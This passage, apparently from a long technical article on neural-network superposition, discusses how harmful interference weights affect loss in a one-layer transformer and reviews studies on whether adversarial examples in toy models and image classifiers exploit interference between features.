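Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the effective ones.

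A third feature, which responds to line breaks in computer code, shows that a large weight can be misleading without clearly being interference. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text and reach it both directly and through attention. The two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount.

The feature's negative weights from other whitespace tokens are more useful. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention, but these weights act like a negative bias that applies only to the other whitespace tokens, so those tokens need much more of that input to activate the feature.

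### How many weights can go?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model had not seen:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, which is 4.94 lower than if it gave every token the same probability. Removing 70% of the virtual weights undoes about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% undoes 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first was much worse. Keeping only the most effective 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

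Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. Mean helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the weights and negative for about 40%, and most of the rest had no effect. Many of the means were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The helpful weights had about 13 times as much total effect as the harmful ones, though the two groups were similar in number.

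Harmful weights might still matter in total. Scaling up the sample to all 331 million weights gives a combined harm of about 0.5 nats per token. This is only a rough estimate, because the effects of removing weights one at a time don't simply add up. The same calculation gives 6.1 nats for the helpful weights, more than the 4.94 nats by which the model improves on uniform guessing.

### What one tiny model leaves open

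These measurements were feasible partly because the transformer had only one layer. Computing helpfulness for every virtual weight takes a lot of compute even in a model this small, and neither measure scales easily to the largest models. Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Those weights may be interference, but nobody had measured their effect on the loss.

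The model also has no normalization layers, so each virtual weight is fixed. With RMSNorm, the effect of a virtual weight would depend on the length of the activation vector. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so some harmful weights might have shrunk with more training.

The transcoder adds some uncertainty to the weights that involve its features, because it doesn't reproduce the MLP perfectly and several of its features respond to more than one thing. Each of the four attention heads probably also has several roles. Weights directly from tokens to logits avoid these problems, so "IN" and "utions" make a better example than most.

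Removing interference still left a model too complex to read. Removing 70% of the virtual weights leaves about 99 million, 34 times the original number of parameters. Keeping fewer weights might help, since an estimated 2.4% of them account for 90% of the total helpfulness. But that is still about 8 million weights, and removing the rest together could have effects that don't appear when weights are removed one at a time.

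Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of units, because the number of weights a model needs can vary greatly with the units used to describe it. For example, with 1,000 tokens that end a word and 1,000 that begin a new one, a rule that the first kind tends to precede the second could take a million weights. It would take only one if each group were a single feature.

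## Can adversarial inputs exploit the interference a network tolerates?

Adversarial inputs can exploit interference in toy models, where a small change spread over many features can push one readout past its threshold. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed, because robustness doesn't always vary with measured superposition.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. A negative bias only has to block the interference that normal inputs cause, which is usually small because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. An attacker can choose changes to the input so that the contributions all have the same sign and add up.

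### One readout under attack

Suppose an attacker changes each feature j by δ_j but leaves feature i alone. The readout of feature i then changes by

Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) δ_j.

The coefficients are the off-diagonal entries in row i of WᵀW. For a perturbation of length ε, the change is largest when each δ_j is proportional to the overlap W_i·W_j, and it then equals

ε √(Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)²).

A random perturbation of the same length typically has an effect √(n − 1) times smaller. This factor is 2 for the pentagon and about 100 for 10,000 features.

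In the earlier example, 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 20 of them have value 1, and a bias blocks readouts up to 0.5. The input has length √20, or about 4.5. The table shows how a perturbation one tenth as long changes the readout of an absent feature.

| Perturbation of length 0.45 | Change in the readout |
|---|---|
| Random | about 0.014 |
| Along the off-diagonal row | 1.41 |
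| Along its positive entries only | 1.0 |

The second perturbation changes the typical feature by only 0.0045 but raises the absent feature's readout by more than a real feature of value 1 would. The last row applies if feature values can't be negative. Compressed sensing's guarantees of exact recovery don't cover this case, because they assume sparse inputs and the perturbed input has thousands of nonzero features.

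Without superposition, the off-diagonal entries are zero. The attacker can then raise the readout of feature i only by raising x_i, so the higher readout correctly reflects a change in the input.

### Vulnerability of the ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues tested their toy model with adversarial perturbations up to 10% as long as the average input. Attacks on very sparse inputs were hard to find by gradient descent, because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient. They instead calculated the most effective perturbation for each output, which lies along that output's full row of WᵀW, and kept the one that did the most harm.

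In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They controlled superposition by changing feature sparsity, which also changes the inputs under attack, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of superposition. More training data wouldn't necessarily reduce this vulnerability, since superposition can be optimal even with unlimited sparse data.

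Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment by training models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 activation probabilities between 1 and 0.1. Under the same kind of attack, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Inputs also become sparser as the activation probability falls, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU outputs open to attack.

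Vulnerability to a gradient-based attack also rose overall, but it dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because the ReLU sets at least one output in each pair to zero, so a perturbation can disturb only the other.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs as well as normal ones. At a given sparsity, this reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the normally trained model had about twice the average off-diagonal interference of the adversarially trained one. This is consistent with perturbed inputs acting like less sparse data, since they make many features slightly active. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too, but needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to remove superposition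 entirely.

These interventions are good evidence of a causal link in the toy model. But the number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain robustness, because the adversarially trained models were often more robust than that number would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlaps are easier to attack than others.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of superposition in the image classifier ResNet18, whose true features are unknown. They compared versions trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with different degrees of adversarial training. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since interference makes reconstruction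 harder.

That inference is weaker than the toy result. Adversarial training seems to have changed the activations, but they could be easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as containing less detail. The experiment also can't show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

They found that attacks also activated more autoencoder features. In the last stage, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under a repeated gradient attack, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. An attack that exploits interference could cause this increase, but so could any unusual input, because an autoencoder trained on normal activations may need more features to describe unfamiliar ones.

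### Toy classifiers with a known correct answer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for which they could recalculate the correct answer after every perturbation. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then computes a score, or logit, for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

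The logit for class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads that class. To move the answer from class s to class t, the best perturbation changes each input in proportion to

v·(w_t − w_s),

where v is the direction along which the network writes that input. If the classes have orthogonal directions, only the evidence for s and t changes. With overlapping directions, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

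Attacks found by gradient descent matched this formula with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. The match is weak evidence by itself, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits in a linear network and would hold even without superposition.

Varying the network's number of dimensions gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The next table gives accuracy under attack for perturbations of length 0.2.

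| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases along each row, which could make the task harder for other reasons. But eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. The lack of room therefore seems to matter much more than the number of classes. (The results for one class per dimension are below 100% perhaps because they include ordinary mistakes or perturbations that change the correct class.)

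The main version of this network has no ReLU, so it tests whether attacks use interference but not whether they can overcome a threshold. Stevinson and colleagues also trained a version with biases and ReLUs on the outputs, and attacks on that version matched the formula about as well.

Interference may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Two networks whose geometries differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps and therefore the same best attacks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data fixed the order of the classes around a circle.

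### Narrow image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, image classifiers built from attention and MLP layers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they varied the layer's width from two to ten. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2/255 of its range.

For each successful attack, they compared its actual effect on the eight classes other than the original and the target with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

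| Width | Average size of cosine similarity between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In narrow networks, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack well. This follows partly from the architecture, because when the layer has width two, all ten logits depend on only two numbers. The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay confined the activations to a few dimensions.

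However, the last column shows that widening the layer barely made the network more robust. The average overlap fell by about four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Assuming attacks never corrected a mistake, they succeeded on about 80% of the correctly classified images at width two and 85% at width ten.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a general loss of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with accuracy on normal ones, while accuracy under attack stayed low. But the figures suggest that interference between the final class directions wasn't the main weakness either. Attacks may have exploited interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, or something unrelated to superposition.

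### Robust training can add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition as well as reduce it. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, one might expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated the share p_i of the total activation that belongs to each autoencoder feature. The effective number of features is

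F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i),

which is 4 if four features have equal shares, and less if some dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training of different strengths to several kinds of image classifier. The effect depended on the task and the size of the network:

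- With two classes, the effective number of features grew to as much as twice its original value. With ten, it fell by up to 60%.
- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The growth in the deepest layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

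They conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping some when they don't. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish ImageNet's many classes and may have had little spare capacity.

The results are evidence against a universal link between robustness and lower superposition, but they don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability. The measure counts features but not how much their directions overlap, so a robust network could have more features in a safer arrangement. The effective number of features can also double without exceeding the number of neurons, in which case the layer isn't in superposition by this measure. Bereska and colleagues report a correlation between adversarial training and changes in superposition, and say the causal link to robustness remains open.

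### Explanations without superposition

Small input changes can add up without interference, even in a network that represents only one feature. Suppose a detector sums 3,000 pixel values with weights of 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the most harmful direction shifts the total by 30. On this basis, Goodfellow and co-workers earlier attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks with many inputs. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes attacks possible, but argue that superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

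Ilyas and co-workers offer another explanation, that networks rely on patterns that help predict the correct class but are easy to alter. They found that networks trained on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's chosen class can still classify normal images correctly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also account for this result if the perturbations consist of useful features that interfere with the target, but they don't test this directly.

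Other researchers attribute vulnerability to weight matrices of low rank. A narrow layer has low rank and also forces directions to overlap, so this explanation is hard to separate from interference. Stevinson and colleagues point out that rank alone doesn't determine the best attack. For example, classes 1 and 2 might have perpendicular directions in a plane. If class 3 lies halfway between them, changing its evidence doesn't help an attacker change the answer from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 instead lies 45° to the other side of class 1, reducing its evidence does help, although the rank is the same.

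Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a large network that weakness may not be interference. Bereska and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting superposition directly, for example with SoLU, and measuring whether the network becomes more robust.
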